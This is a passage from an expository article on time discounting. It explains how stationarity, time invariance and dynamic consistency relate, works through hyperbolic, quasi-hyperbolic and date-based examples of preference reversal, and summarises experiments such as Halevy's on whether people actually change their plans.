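Everything moves d days later, and then the decision date moves back. The proof uses no discount weights or utility function, so it also applies to agents that don't maximise a discounted sum.

An agent can also have exactly one of the properties. The table shows how large a reward must be to make up for waiting five days for it instead of taking 100. The first two columns give answers to questions asked on day 0, and the third gives the answer to a question asked on day 10. Halevy's experiment, described in a later section, measured three amounts of this kind.

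| Agent | Asked on day 0 about days 0 and 5 | Asked on day 0 about days 10 and 15 | Asked on day 10 about days 10 and 15 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 129 | 129 | 129 | All three |
| Exponential, but γ falls from 0.95 on day 0 to 0.90 on day 10 | 129 | 129 | 169 | Stationarity only |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 200 | 133 | 200 | Time invariance only |
| Date-based, losing 10% a day until day 10 and 5% a day afterwards | 169 | 129 | 129 | Consistency only |

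Stationarity makes the first two amounts equal, time invariance makes the first and last equal, and consistency makes the last two equal. The hyperbolic agent asks for 200 whenever the smaller reward is immediate, on any date. The date-based agent asks for more on day 0 because it discounts the days before day 10 at a higher rate, and on day 10 it keeps its earlier answer.

### How Strotz's result is misreported

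The date-based agent in the table is consistent but does not discount at a constant rate. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) nonetheless credits Strotz with showing that discounting at a constant rate is the only consistent kind. Such reports are common, and Drouhin describes the belief behind them as conventional wisdom.

The missing premise is time invariance. If an agent is time invariant, consistency implies stationarity by Halevy's proposition, and when the discount weights multiply utility, only exponential discounting is stationary. Without time invariance, consistency does not imply stationarity. According to Halevy, most of the literature has implicitly assumed time invariance, which explains why attempts to understand inconsistent behaviour have focused on failures of stationarity.

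The usual report is true if "discount function" means a function of delay, but that meaning doesn't fit the 2023 paper. Its agents discount geometrically on each date, but their discount factor γ can change from one decision date to the next, like that of the agent in the second row of the table. The paper is right that such agents can be inconsistent, but the inconsistency comes from the change in γ. Strotz's theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns a single delay curve.

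Lattimore and Hutter state that among sliding discount functions, which depend on delay alone, only geometric (exponential) ones are consistent. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* likewise distinguishes "relative" discounting, which depends on the delay, from "absolute" discounting, under which the consumer can choose the best plan once and for all.

Drouhin says the confusion arises because the answer depends on which set of models one considers. The table lists three sets and, for each, the benefit that a consumer deciding at date k assigns to consuming c at date t.

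| Models searched | Consistent models among them |
|---|---|
| f(t − k) × u(c) | γ^(t − k) × u(c) |
| w(k, t) × u(c) | a(k) × b(t) × u(c) |
| f(t − k) × u(c, t) | γ^(t − k) × u(c, t) |

Only the models in the first row are time invariant by construction, and these are the models that the usual account describes. Strotz's own model is in the last row. It lets u vary with the date, so he did not assume time invariance in Halevy's sense, and his consistent consumers include people whose utility from consumption depends on birthdays or seasons. Drouhin complains that later researchers remembered the exponential curve but forgot that u could change.

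Stationarity leads to the same equation without involving later decisions, which is another source of confusion. Suppose an agent on day 0 is indifferent between x now and y in s days, so that x = y × f(s). If its preferences are stationary, it is also indifferent when both rewards move d days later, so x × f(d) = y × f(s + d). Dividing the second equation by the first gives f(s + d) = f(s) × f(d), as before. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans based an axiomatic theory of discounting on stationarity, and *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) simplified and generalised it. Economists therefore had two arguments for the exponential curve, one about plans over time and one about choices on a single day, and their premises were easy to mistake for each other.

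A slightly weaker form of stationarity leads to the same result. Under exact stationarity, the ratio of f(s + d) to f(s) × f(d) is 1. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) allows the ratio to differ from 1 by up to a fixed multiple of f(s + d), so the permitted error shrinks as the delays grow. If f falls steadily towards zero, it must still be exactly exponential. We can show this by adding a third, very long delay to s and d and splitting the total wait in different ways. The errors in all the splits vanish as the third delay grows, so f(s + d) must equal f(s) × f(d) exactly.

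### Consistent preferences that are not stationary

Stationarity has little appeal of its own. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*, used it to derive exponential discounting for single dated rewards, but wrote that they "know of no persuasive argument for stationarity" as a psychological assumption (quoted by Drouhin). People treat it as a rule of rationality largely because of its supposed link with changes of plan. *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* notes that people widely believe violations of stationarity lead to preference reversals. Such violations need not lead to reversals if time invariance does not hold.

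In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. They had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow and know that they will have some in nine days. They would rather have wine today than not, but would rather not have it in ten days, because they will have had some the day before. Moving the choice ten days later reverses their preference, so their preferences are not stationary. But when the tenth day arrives they still prefer no wine, so their preferences are consistent over time.

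By Halevy's proposition, these preferences can't be time invariant if they are consistent but not stationary. This looks odd, because the person's taste for wine hasn't changed. Schwarz's explanation is that time invariance leaves out what happens on the neighbouring days. On both dates, the person would like wine if they had none on the days on either side, and would rather go without if they had drunk some the day before.

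Schwarz uses this to object to Halevy, who says that his framework doesn't require preferences about one date to be independent of what happens on other dates. Schwarz argues that even asking whether someone prefers x on day s to y on day t assumes this independence. We could instead treat each option as a complete history with nothing else in it, but few real choices are like that. If histories include the past as well as the future, and time invariance applies to whole histories, time invariance and consistency no longer imply stationarity.

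The proposition still holds, since it follows from the definitions, but the objection limits where we can apply it. The objection matters less for a small extra payment, whose value may depend little on what happened the previous day, than for wine or meals. The discounted sum can also handle the example if the reward from a glass of wine depends on earlier glasses, as Lattimore and Hutter's rewards do. The agent's preferences between dated amounts of utility can then be stationary even though its preferences between dated glasses of wine are not.

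The uniqueness of the exponential curve for known dates does not settle how to value payments at uncertain dates. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) studies payments that arrive at a random time and uses Halevy's reasoning to justify stationarity for them. If someone prefers one such payment to another, time invariance preserves the preference when the decision and both payments move later by the same fixed amount. Consistency then requires the same preference between the delayed payments at the original decision date. But several ways of valuing random dates satisfy stationarity, and taking the expected value of an exponential weight is only one of them.

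### Constant discount rates when tastes change

Public institutions often keep the same discount rates while the people in charge, and their priorities, change. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) models this with fixed delay-based weights and a utility function that can change between decision dates. Such an institution may abandon its plans even with a constant discount rate, because a new official wants different things. So the usual test of consistency can't show whether the discount rates are also at fault.

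Webb separates the two causes by asking officials to compare periods of time. Suppose a service could improve from basic to good for one of two periods, 2040 to 2045 or 2050 to 2060. Each official can decide what counts as basic and good, so their answer depends only on how much weight the discount schedule gives to each period. Webb proves that, given some standard assumptions and a fixed delay-based schedule, the ranking of periods stays the same on every decision date if and only if the discount rate is constant. Strotz's conclusion therefore holds for the weights even when the utility function changes with the decision date.

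The United States currently recommends a constant rate of 2% a year for public projects, which passes this test. The United Kingdom uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. If these rates apply year by year, an official in 2026 discounts a benefit in 2067 by 3% relative to the same benefit in 2066, because both are about 40 years away. In 2046, when both are about 20 years away, an official using the same schedule discounts the later benefit by 3.5% relative to the earlier one.

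## How hyperbolic discounting reverses choices, and whether people do the same

The hyperbolic agent in the running example restarts its discount curve at every decision. With κ = 0.2 per day, it divides each reward by 1 + 0.2 × delay, which gives these values:

| Decision date | 100 on day 10 | 150 on day 15 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/3 = 33.3 | 150/4 = 37.5 | 150 |
| Day 5 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 | Neither |
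| Day 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/2 = 75 | 100 |

On day 0, the agent plans to wait for the 150. After day 5, it prefers the 100, although the 100 isn't available until day 10. On day 10, it takes the 100. The rewards, their dates and the agent's information are the same as on day 0, so this is a preference reversal. By its own day-0 weights, the agent ends up with 4.2 units less than the 37.5 it had expected.

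### The switching delay

Suppose an agent can have a smaller reward S after a delay of D, or a larger reward L after a delay of D + Δ. It prefers the larger reward when

L/(1 + κ(D + Δ)) > S/(1 + κD).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(L − S)(1 + κD) > κSΔ,

and solving for D gives

D > SΔ/(L − S) − 1/κ.

The right-hand side is the switching delay, which in the running example is 100 × 5/50 − 1/0.2, or 5 days. The agent wants to wait for the larger reward as long as the smaller one is more than five days away.

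The switching delay is positive only if L is less than S(1 + κΔ), the smallest later reward for which the agent would wait Δ days when it could have S immediately. In the example, this amount is 200. If the later reward were 200 or more, the agent would still be willing to wait on day 10, so its choice would not reverse.

A later reward that is too small also prevents a reversal. If it were 110, the switching delay would be 45 days. On day 0 the 100 is only 10 days away, so the agent would already prefer it and would never plan to wait. An agent that starts on day 0 reverses its choice only if the later reward is between about 133 and 200.

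A higher κ makes the switching delay longer, but never longer than SΔ/(L − S), which is 10 days here. So on day 0 the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 150, however steeply it discounts. It changes its mind after day 1 if κ = 1, but never does if κ is 0.1 or below.

### Why the ratio of the weights moves

The agent waits if the weight on day 15 is more than two-thirds of the weight on day 10. For hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.2, this ratio is

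(1 + 0.2(10 − k))/(1 + 0.2(15 − k)),

which is 0.75 on day 0, 0.667 on day 5 and 0.5 on day 10.

The ratio falls because the smaller reward's weight always grows faster. As a reward approaches, its weight grows at the discount rate for the remaining delay, κ/(1 + κ × delay). This rate is higher at shorter delays, and the smaller reward is always five days closer. On day 0, the smaller reward's weight grows at 6.7% a day and the larger reward's at 5%. On day 10, the rates are 20% and 10%. Under exponential discounting, all weights grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays fixed.

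*The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (Destefano and Martinez, 2010) measures inconsistency by the slope of the discount rate. The slope is zero for an exponential curve. For a hyperbolic curve it is minus the square of the discount rate, so the rate falls fastest when the reward is near. This measure makes sense only for weights that depend on delay.

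### The quasi-hyperbolic reversal

A quasi-hyperbolic agent changes its mind more suddenly. If β = 0.6 and δ = 1, every future reward has a weight of 0.6 and an immediate one has a weight of 1. From day 0 to day 9, the agent values the two rewards at 60 and 90 and plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, the smaller reward becomes immediate and its value rises to 100, while the larger one's stays at 90, so the agent takes the smaller reward.

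In general, the agent plans to wait if δ^Δ × L is greater than S, but takes the smaller reward on the day it becomes available if βδ^Δ × L is less than S. With these values of β and δ, the agent reverses its choice for any later reward between 100 and about 167. The ratio of the two weights stays at 1 until day 9, then drops to 0.6.

This difference matters for experiments. If an experimenter delays both payments by a week, only the hyperbolic agent, not the quasi-hyperbolic one, still has a reason to treat the sooner payment specially. The length of the present also matters, and *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) points out that the quasi-hyperbolic model doesn't specify it. If the present lasts an hour, a payment "within a day" is already in the future.

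### Steep discounting alone causes no reversal

An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 is far more impatient than the hyperbolic agent, whose weights fall by at most 17% a day. But the exponential agent plans from the start to take the 100, and does. Cheung (2024) similarly compares two exponential choosers. The more impatient one prefers the smaller reward at every date, and the less impatient one always prefers the larger.

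A patient hyperbolic agent, on the other hand, can reverse its choices. With κ = 0.01, the first day of waiting reduces a reward's value by only 1%. If the agent can choose between 100 and a reward of 104 five days later, its switching delay is 25 days. A month ahead, it plans to wait for the 104, but once the 100 is available, it takes the 100.

We can't tell from someone's impatience whether they are inconsistent. A person who always spends their wages on payday may be doing what they planned.

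### Static and dynamic reversals in people

Many experiments on hyperbolic discounting ask people several questions on a single day. In 1995, Keren and Roelofsma offered people a choice between two payments four weeks apart. Read and colleagues report that 82% chose the smaller payment when it was immediate, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the experimenters shortened both delays.

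These are static reversals, which show that people's preferences are not stationary. That is the only conclusion in the 1995 abstract reporting the 34 switches. People break a plan only in a dynamic reversal, where they choose between two rewards on fixed calendar dates and then choose differently when asked again later.

Researchers often treat choosing differently at different delays as the same thing as changing one's mind over time. For example, Destefano and Martinez describe someone who prefers $15 in a year and a week to $10 in a year, but $10 today to $15 in a week, and call this person dynamically inconsistent. The person could give both answers in the same minute. To conclude that they will change their mind in a year, we must also assume time invariance, meaning that a year from now they will treat "today" and "in a week" as they do now.

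Read and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. A teenage boy wants to buy a present for his girlfriend, whose birthday is in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late. He also prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks, since both sums would come after the birthday. His answers form a static reversal. But in week 26 no birthday will be coming up, so he will still want to wait for the $110.

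Static tests can also miss people who change their plans. The exponential agent whose γ decreases between day 0 and day 10 would pass a static test on both days.

Even a dynamic reversal may not come from discounting. In 1984, Christensen-Szalanski found that many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful. Researchers often cite this as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. Read and colleagues note that nearly all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may not have known how painful labour would be. Women who had given birth before mostly stuck to their original choice.

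### Halevy's experiment

An experimenter has to question the same people on two dates to separate stationarity, time invariance and consistency. Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They attended a tutorial every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

In week 0, each student filled in four choice lists. Each line offered a choice between a fixed payment and another payment one week later. In two of the lists, the fixed payment was $100 and the later one ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. In the other two, all amounts were a tenth as large. For each size, one list offered the fixed payment immediately and the other offered it in four weeks. In week 4, the students again filled in lists with an immediate payment.

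The line at which a student switches to the later payment shows how much they must be paid to wait a week. Each payment size gives three such amounts, two from week 0 and one from week 4. Comparing them shows which of the three properties the student has, as in the earlier table of four agents.

Halevy could not pay students for both sets of choices about weeks 4 and 5, because they might have chosen one sooner and one later payment to even out their income. In the main experiment, he told them from the start that they would choose again, and he used a coin toss to decide which week's choices would count. But a student might give the same answers twice just to avoid the gamble, and so look consistent.

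He therefore ran a second experiment with a gap of five weeks. This time the students knew there would be a second session but not what it would involve. For the later pair of dates, only their week-5 choices counted. Halevy concedes that this came close to contradicting what he had told them in week 0. In both experiments, the roll of a twelve-sided die determined which line was paid. He paid four students in each tutorial section from the $100 lists and the others from the $10 lists.

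In the main experiment, 130 students completed both sessions. Halevy excluded ten who switched back and forth within a list and three who always chose the later payment, leaving 117. In the second experiment, he excluded four of 63 students for switching back and forth, leaving 59. The table shows how many students had each combination of properties on the $100 lists.

| Properties | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
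|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment, 48% of the students were consistent, 56% were stationary and 45% were time invariant. In the second experiment, the shares were 42%, 58% and 47%. A student who is indifferent on some line could choose either payment, so a difference of $1 between two lists may not reflect a difference in preferences. If we ignore such differences, 60% of the students in the main experiment and 56% in the second were consistent. The similar results suggest that the students in the main experiment were not just hedging against the coin toss.

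Delay-based hyperbolic weights predict that a student will be time invariant and will ask for more to give up an immediate payment than to give up a distant one. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 fit this pattern.

The lists could have missed some very impatient hyperbolic discounters. The agent in the running example would need $240 in a week to give up an immediate $100, and about $121 in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks. Both amounts are above the highest payment on the lists, so the agent would take the sooner payment on every line and Halevy would count it as consistent. But only three students in the main experiment did this on all three $100 lists, so there can't have been many such cases.

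The students' week-0 answers were a poor predictor of whether they would keep to their choices later. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 had given stationary answers in week 0. Of the 51 students whose week-0 answers were not stationary, 15 kept to their earlier choices.

Hyperbolic weights also predict that people who change their minds will become less patient. In the main experiment, 37 of the inconsistent students became less patient and 24 became more patient. In the second, the numbers were 22 and 12. Halevy couldn't rule out an even split in either experiment, but the combined split is 59 to 36, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in forty.

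Some of these students may simply have needed cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 in every choice on the week 0 list or the week 4 list. Only four of the 25 were time invariant, and 18 were among the 37 students who became less patient. Halevy suggests that students who can't easily borrow become very impatient in weeks when they run short of money.

### Other experiments with money

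Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email. In the first, 128 people answered questions on four consecutive Tuesdays. On the first Tuesday they chose between £20 within a day and £21 in a week, and between similar pairs of payments further ahead. On the later Tuesdays they chose again between the payments still to come.

The usual static reversal appeared on the first Tuesday, when 47% of people chose the smaller payment if it was immediate and 38% or 39% did if it was further away. But when the later pairs came near, only 41%, 37% and 39% chose the smaller payment. On average, people hardly changed their minds, although a hyperbolic discounter who gave the same answers on the first Tuesday would have.

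In the second experiment, the immediate reward came sooner. 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later, they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, and those who chose the $20 received it within an hour. Of the 39 people who changed their minds, 19 became less patient and 20 became more patient.

Earlier experiments had found large shifts in both directions. In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel asked patients in a substance abuse programme to choose between a sum on Friday and 25% more the following Monday, then let them choose again on Friday. In 2009, Sayman and Öncüler ran a similar test on business students. In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead, then let them change their choice just before eating. The table gives the number of changes in each direction, and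 some people appear more than once.

| Experiment | Became less patient | Became more patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |
| Halevy, main experiment | 37 | 24 |
| Halevy, second experiment | 22 | 12 |

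Read and colleagues think social pressure explains the opposite results of the patients and the business students. Members of each group could discuss their choices. The patients may have encouraged each other to take money for the weekend, while the business students may have encouraged each other to take the better return. The patients also had less reason to think about their first choices, because those choices were not binding.

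The snack experiment gives the clearest support for hyperbolic discounting, but it relies on the assumption that the benefits of fruit come mainly in the future. Otherwise, fruit doesn't count as the larger, later reward. Read and colleagues compare the snack choices with those of a diner who always books a table at a Thai restaurant and then eats at a Greek one. To attribute the diner's switch to hyperbolic discounting, we would need evidence that Greek food gives pleasure sooner and Thai food gives more pleasure overall.

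Students and volunteers may not be typical of the wider population. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, drew their sample at random from the Danish civil register. They tested 413 adults in autumn 2009 and 182 of them again between April and October 2010. Participants chose between a smaller sum, either 1,500 or 3,000 kroner, and a larger sum paid two weeks to a year later. They also chose between lotteries, which let the researchers separate discounting from the curvature of utility.

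Harrison and colleagues fitted quasi-hyperbolic weights to each round of answers, correcting for people who declined to take part or dropped out. In 2009 the average β was 1.002, showing no sign of extra weight on the present, and the average long-run discount rate was 10.9% a year. In 2010 the average β was 0.989 and the discount rate was 7.5%. They rejected both time invariance and dynamic consistency, even though the 2009 answers alone had looked like exponential discounting.

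The change doesn't fit a hyperbolic curve with a fixed κ. Suppose someone with these average weights is due to receive 3,000 kroner in 2010, ignoring the curvature of utility. In 2009, they would ask for a total of about 3,330 kroner to wait another year beyond the due date, or about 3,026 to wait another month. When the payment is due, they would ask for only about 3,260 to wait the year, but about 3,052 to wait the month. They become more patient about long waits and less patient about short ones, whereas a hyperbolic discounter would become less patient about both.

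### Experiments with work

Choices about money may be weak evidence of how people discount, because people can borrow or save and so spend the money at another time. They can't borrow or save an evening of tedious work, so Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, asked people when they wanted to do such work.

The researchers recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment, and analysed the choices of 80. Each task took about a minute and involved either copying a blurry string of Greek letters or clearing rows in Tetris. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Each task done in week 2 saved between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3, depending on the exchange rate offered. In week 2, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then picked one of each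 participant's divisions at random, and the participant had to carry it out.

Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the choice affected only when they worked. They also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week, so putting off the rest would not save them from logging on. They knew how dull the tasks were before they made any plans.

In week 1, participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When they chose again in week 2, they assigned 24.1, or 9% fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for work. The same people divided cash between dates, and the estimates of β for those choices were 0.97 and 0.99. A person's β for work was almost unrelated to their β for money.

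With β = 0.89 and δ = 1, an agent reverses its choice only if the later reward is at most about 12% larger than the sooner one. The running example therefore exaggerates the typical effect, because its later reward is 50% larger and this agent would wait for it as planned.

Halevy questions whether the difference between work and money comes from discounting. Participants first divided the work in the laboratory in week 1 and then again online in week 2, so the setting changed as well as the date. The week-1 choices also had a 10% chance of determining the work they had to do, compared with 90% for the week-2 choices, and Halevy notes that people respond to such differences in risk. When Augenblick and colleagues repeated the experiment with different people and equal chances, the gap between planned and actual work was significant only at high exchange rates.

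Risk may also make present bias look smaller than it is. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and once when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If this is true in general, experiments that carry out only one of each person's choices, picked at random, will underestimate present bias. The gift certificate results show no such pattern, however. Among the people certain to receive the certificate they chose, six became less patient and eight more patient.

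### How much hyperbolic weights explain

Delay-based hyperbolic weights can explain why people, on average, put off unpleasant work, and perhaps a small part of the changes in choices about money. They can't explain why some people become more patient, because as two rewards approach, a hyperbolic agent may switch from the larger to the smaller, but never from the smaller to the larger. In the Augenblick experiment, 29% of the participants were biased towards the future in their choices about work.

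Some supporters of hyperbolic discounting reply that experiments with money hide people's natural impatience. Ainslie suggests that when rewards invite mental arithmetic, people give the answers they have learned to give. Read and colleagues object that this treats impatience as more fundamental than patience without giving a reason. Another reply is that people remember their first choice and repeat it. But many people changed their choices, and memory wouldn't explain why equal numbers changed in each direction.

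When Read and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, many of those who had become less patient mentioned something they hadn't foreseen. One had just given notice at work and felt short of money. Another had forgotten that her husband's birthday was coming up. People can think of a use for money today more easily than a use for money in three weeks, so they may underestimate their future needs even if they don't discount hyperbolically.

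Sights and smells may also change people's minds. The economist George Loewenstein argues that they trigger hunger and other drives, which affect choices. Someone may plan to eat fruit and then choose bacon because they can smell it frying. Food we can smell is usually food we can soon eat, so we can easily mistake the effect of the smell for an effect of time. If Loewenstein is right, the smell should have the same effect on someone writing a shopping list for next week.

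Unexpected needs make it hard to prove inconsistency. Suppose someone must say on day 0 whether they want the 100 or the 150. They think there is an 80% chance that they will be short of cash on day 10, in which case taking the 100 would be better by 10 units. Otherwise, waiting would be better by 100 units. On average, waiting is better by 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10, or 12 units, so they choose to wait. If such people can choose again on day 10, four out of five will switch to the 100, even though all of them are consistent.

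Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that if people may learn something between the two choices, an experimenter can reject consistency only when the later ranking of some pair of options always reverses the earlier one. The result assumes that people have a favourite option and like others less the further they are from it. Experiments rarely find such a complete reversal.

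The problem is easier to solve if people can put a price on their options. In the example, the person would need 12 units on day 0 to give up waiting. On day 10 the price would be 100 units or −10, depending on the person's need for cash, and the average would again be 12. If the average price on day 10 were lower, and the person had judged the chances correctly, new information could not explain the difference.

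People's willingness to bind themselves is further evidence. Someone who expects to be tempted may want to restrict their later choices, while someone who only expects to learn more should want to keep them open. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their early or late division of the next block of work would be more likely to count. When the choice was free, 59% favoured the early one. In week 2, these people had cut their planned work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others. New information alone can't easily explain this link. But the preference was weak, since 91% favoured the late division when the early one cost 25 cents.

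Casari and Dragone (2015) also followed people's plans over several dates. They found that many people reversed their choices, many wanted flexibility, and neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain the results.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see what people do but not what they planned. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2017), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, studied the spending of Spanish households over periods of up to two years. A model of quasi-hyperbolic discounting in which households foresee their changes of mind fitted the data better than exponential discounting, even after a correction for the model's extra parameter. The average β was about 0.84. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) reassesses this approach and finds that inconsistency is very difficult to test for using only the choices people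 end up making.

Other preferences can produce similar spending. In *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, Cosaert and Potoms also analysed quarterly data from Spanish households. Their model assumes that people enjoy anticipating future consumption and remembering past consumption, and it could explain the households' spending without any inconsistency.

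## A hyperbolic curve tied to a fixed date

The hyperbolic agent in the running example takes the 100 because it restarts its discount curve at every decision. Suppose instead that it draws the curve once, on day 0, and leaves each weight on its calendar date:

w(k, t) = 1/(1 + κt) for every decision date k.

With κ = 0.2, day 10 has a weight of 1/3 and day 15 a weight of 1/4, no matter when the agent decides. Every column of the matrix contains the same numbers, so the weights meet the condition for dynamic consistency with a(k) = 1.

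The agent values the two rewards at 33.3 and 37.5 on both day 0 and day 10, so on day 10 it still waits for the 150. The delay-based agent always gives an immediate reward a weight of 1. To compare the two agents, we can multiply the day-k column by 1 + κk, which doesn't change any choices.

| Decision date | Date-based: 100 on day 10 | Date-based: 150 on day 15 | Delay-based: 100 on day 10 | Delay-based: 150 on day 15 |
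|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Day 5 | 66.7 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 112.5 | 100 | 75 |

The two agents have identical weights on day 0, so they would make the same choice between any two streams. On later days, they judge the same wait differently. For the date-based agent, waiting from day 10 to day 11 always reduces a reward's value by about 6%. The delay-based agent agrees on day 0, but on day 10 it puts the reduction at 17%.

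### A rate parameter that falls with age

The date-based agent still discounts hyperbolically by delay on each day, but with a different κ. After rescaling, its weight on date t is (1 + κk)/(1 + κt). The denominator equals (1 + κk) + κ(t − k), so dividing top and bottom by 1 + κk gives

(1 + κk)/(1 + κt) = 1/(1 + κ_k(t − k)), where κ_k = κ/(1 + κk).

In the example, κ_k is 0.2 on day 0, 0.1 on day 5 and 0.067 on day 10. On day 10, a reward five days away therefore has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.067 × 5), or 0.75, so the 150 is worth 112.5.

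The reciprocal, 1/κ_k = 1/κ + k, shows the pace of the fall more clearly. It is the delay that halves a reward's value, and it grows by one day each day, from 5 days on day 0 to 10 days on day 5 and 15 days on day 10.

No other pace is consistent. Suppose an agent uses the weights 1/(1 + κ_k(t − k)), with any positive κ_k it likes on each day. Consistency requires a positive a(k) such that

1 + κ_0 t = a(k) × (1 + κ_k(t − k)) for every t from k onward.

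At t = k this gives a(k) = 1 + κ_0 k. Both sides are straight lines in t, so their slopes must also match, giving κ_0 = a(k) × κ_k. Hence κ_k = κ_0/(1 + κ_0 k).

If κ falls too slowly, the agent still gives in to some smaller, sooner rewards. Suppose κ falls from 0.2 on day 0 to 0.09 on day 10, and the later reward is 140. On day 0 the agent values the 100 at 33.3 and the 140 at 35, so it plans to wait. On day 10 the 140 is worth only 96.6, so it takes the 100. If κ falls too fast, the agent changes its mind in the other direction. With a later reward of 120 and a κ of 0.03 on day 10, it plans on day 0 to take the 100, but on day 10 it decides to wait because the 120 is worth 104.

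An agent waits as long as the smaller reward is further away than the switching delay from the previous section, SΔ/(L − S) − 1/κ. For the delay-based agent, the switching delay stays at five days. For the date-based agent, 1/κ_k grows by a day each day, so the switching delay falls as fast as the reward approaches. This pace prevents a reversal because the reward always stays five days further away than the switching delay. Between day 0 and day 10, the time to the smaller reward falls from 10 days to 0, and the switching delay falls from 5 days to −5.

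### Why κ might fall

Learning about an unknown risk can make κ fall in this way. Lemoine (2015), in *Age-Induced Acceleration of Time*, proposes a psychological reason: time seems to pass faster as people get older. In 1877, Janet suggested that the felt length of a year is inversely proportional to age, so a year feels five times as long at 10 as at 50. To someone of age k, a wait until age t then has a felt length of (t − k)/k. If the person discounts felt time hyperbolically, with a rate parameter of 1, the weight is

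1/(1 + (t − k)/k) = k/t.

This is a factor for the decision date times a factor for the reward date, so the person is consistent. As a date comes closer, the hyperbolic curve raises the discount rate around it, but ageing makes each year feel shorter, which lowers the rate by the same amount.

The result assumes that people expect time to keep passing at its present pace. If they foresee the acceleration instead, the felt wait becomes log(t/k), and Lemoine proves that they must discount felt time exponentially to be consistent. At a discount rate of 1, this gives e^(−log(t/k)), which is again k/t. So a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee the acceleration can have the same consistent weights as an exponential discounter who does.

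Lemoine suggests that the acceleration of time may explain why people who give hyperbolic answers on one day often don't reverse their choices later, as in the experiments of Read and colleagues and of Halevy. The time scales make this doubtful. If we ignore the curvature of utility, a student who needs $110 in a week to give up $100 now has a κ of about 0.014 per day, so 1/κ is 70 days. To stay consistent over the four weeks of Halevy's main experiment, 1/κ would have to rise to 98 days, so κ would have to fall by 29%. But after four weeks of ageing, a week feels only about 0.4% shorter to a 19-year-old.

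The explanation works only if the student's sense of time depends on a clock that started about 70 days before the experiment. Lemoine allows the clock to start later than birth, for example when a person's economic life begins, but that is still too early for most students.

### Power discounting

The weights k/t belong to a wider family. With κ = 0.2, the date-based weight 1/(1 + κt) equals 5/(t + 5), so it is proportional to 1/t on a clock that started five days before day 0. Power discounting raises t to a power:

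w(k, t) = t^(−β), with β above 1.

Day numbering starts at 1 because the weight is undefined at t = 0. The exponent β is unrelated to the β of quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

The exponent β must exceed 1 if the agent faces endless streams. With β = 1, the weights add up to infinity, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight. The delay-based hyperbolic agent's weights add up to infinity too. The agent then couldn't rank one unit a day forever above half a unit a day. With β above 1, the weights from day k onward have a finite total of about k^(1−β)/(β − 1). Raising 1 + κt to a power above 1 also makes the total finite for the date-based hyperbolic curve, and it leaves the formula for κ_k unchanged.

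Under power discounting, an agent looks further ahead as it ages. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this by the effective horizon, the number of days that contain half of the remaining weight. For β = 2, the weights from day k onward add up to about 1/k and those from day 2k onward to about 1/(2k), so the effective horizon on day k is about k days. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which Hutter also considers, the horizon is exactly k days. Each of these weights equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the terms after 1/k cancel and the weights from day k onward add up to exactly 1/k.

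For other exponents, the effective horizon is about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) × k.

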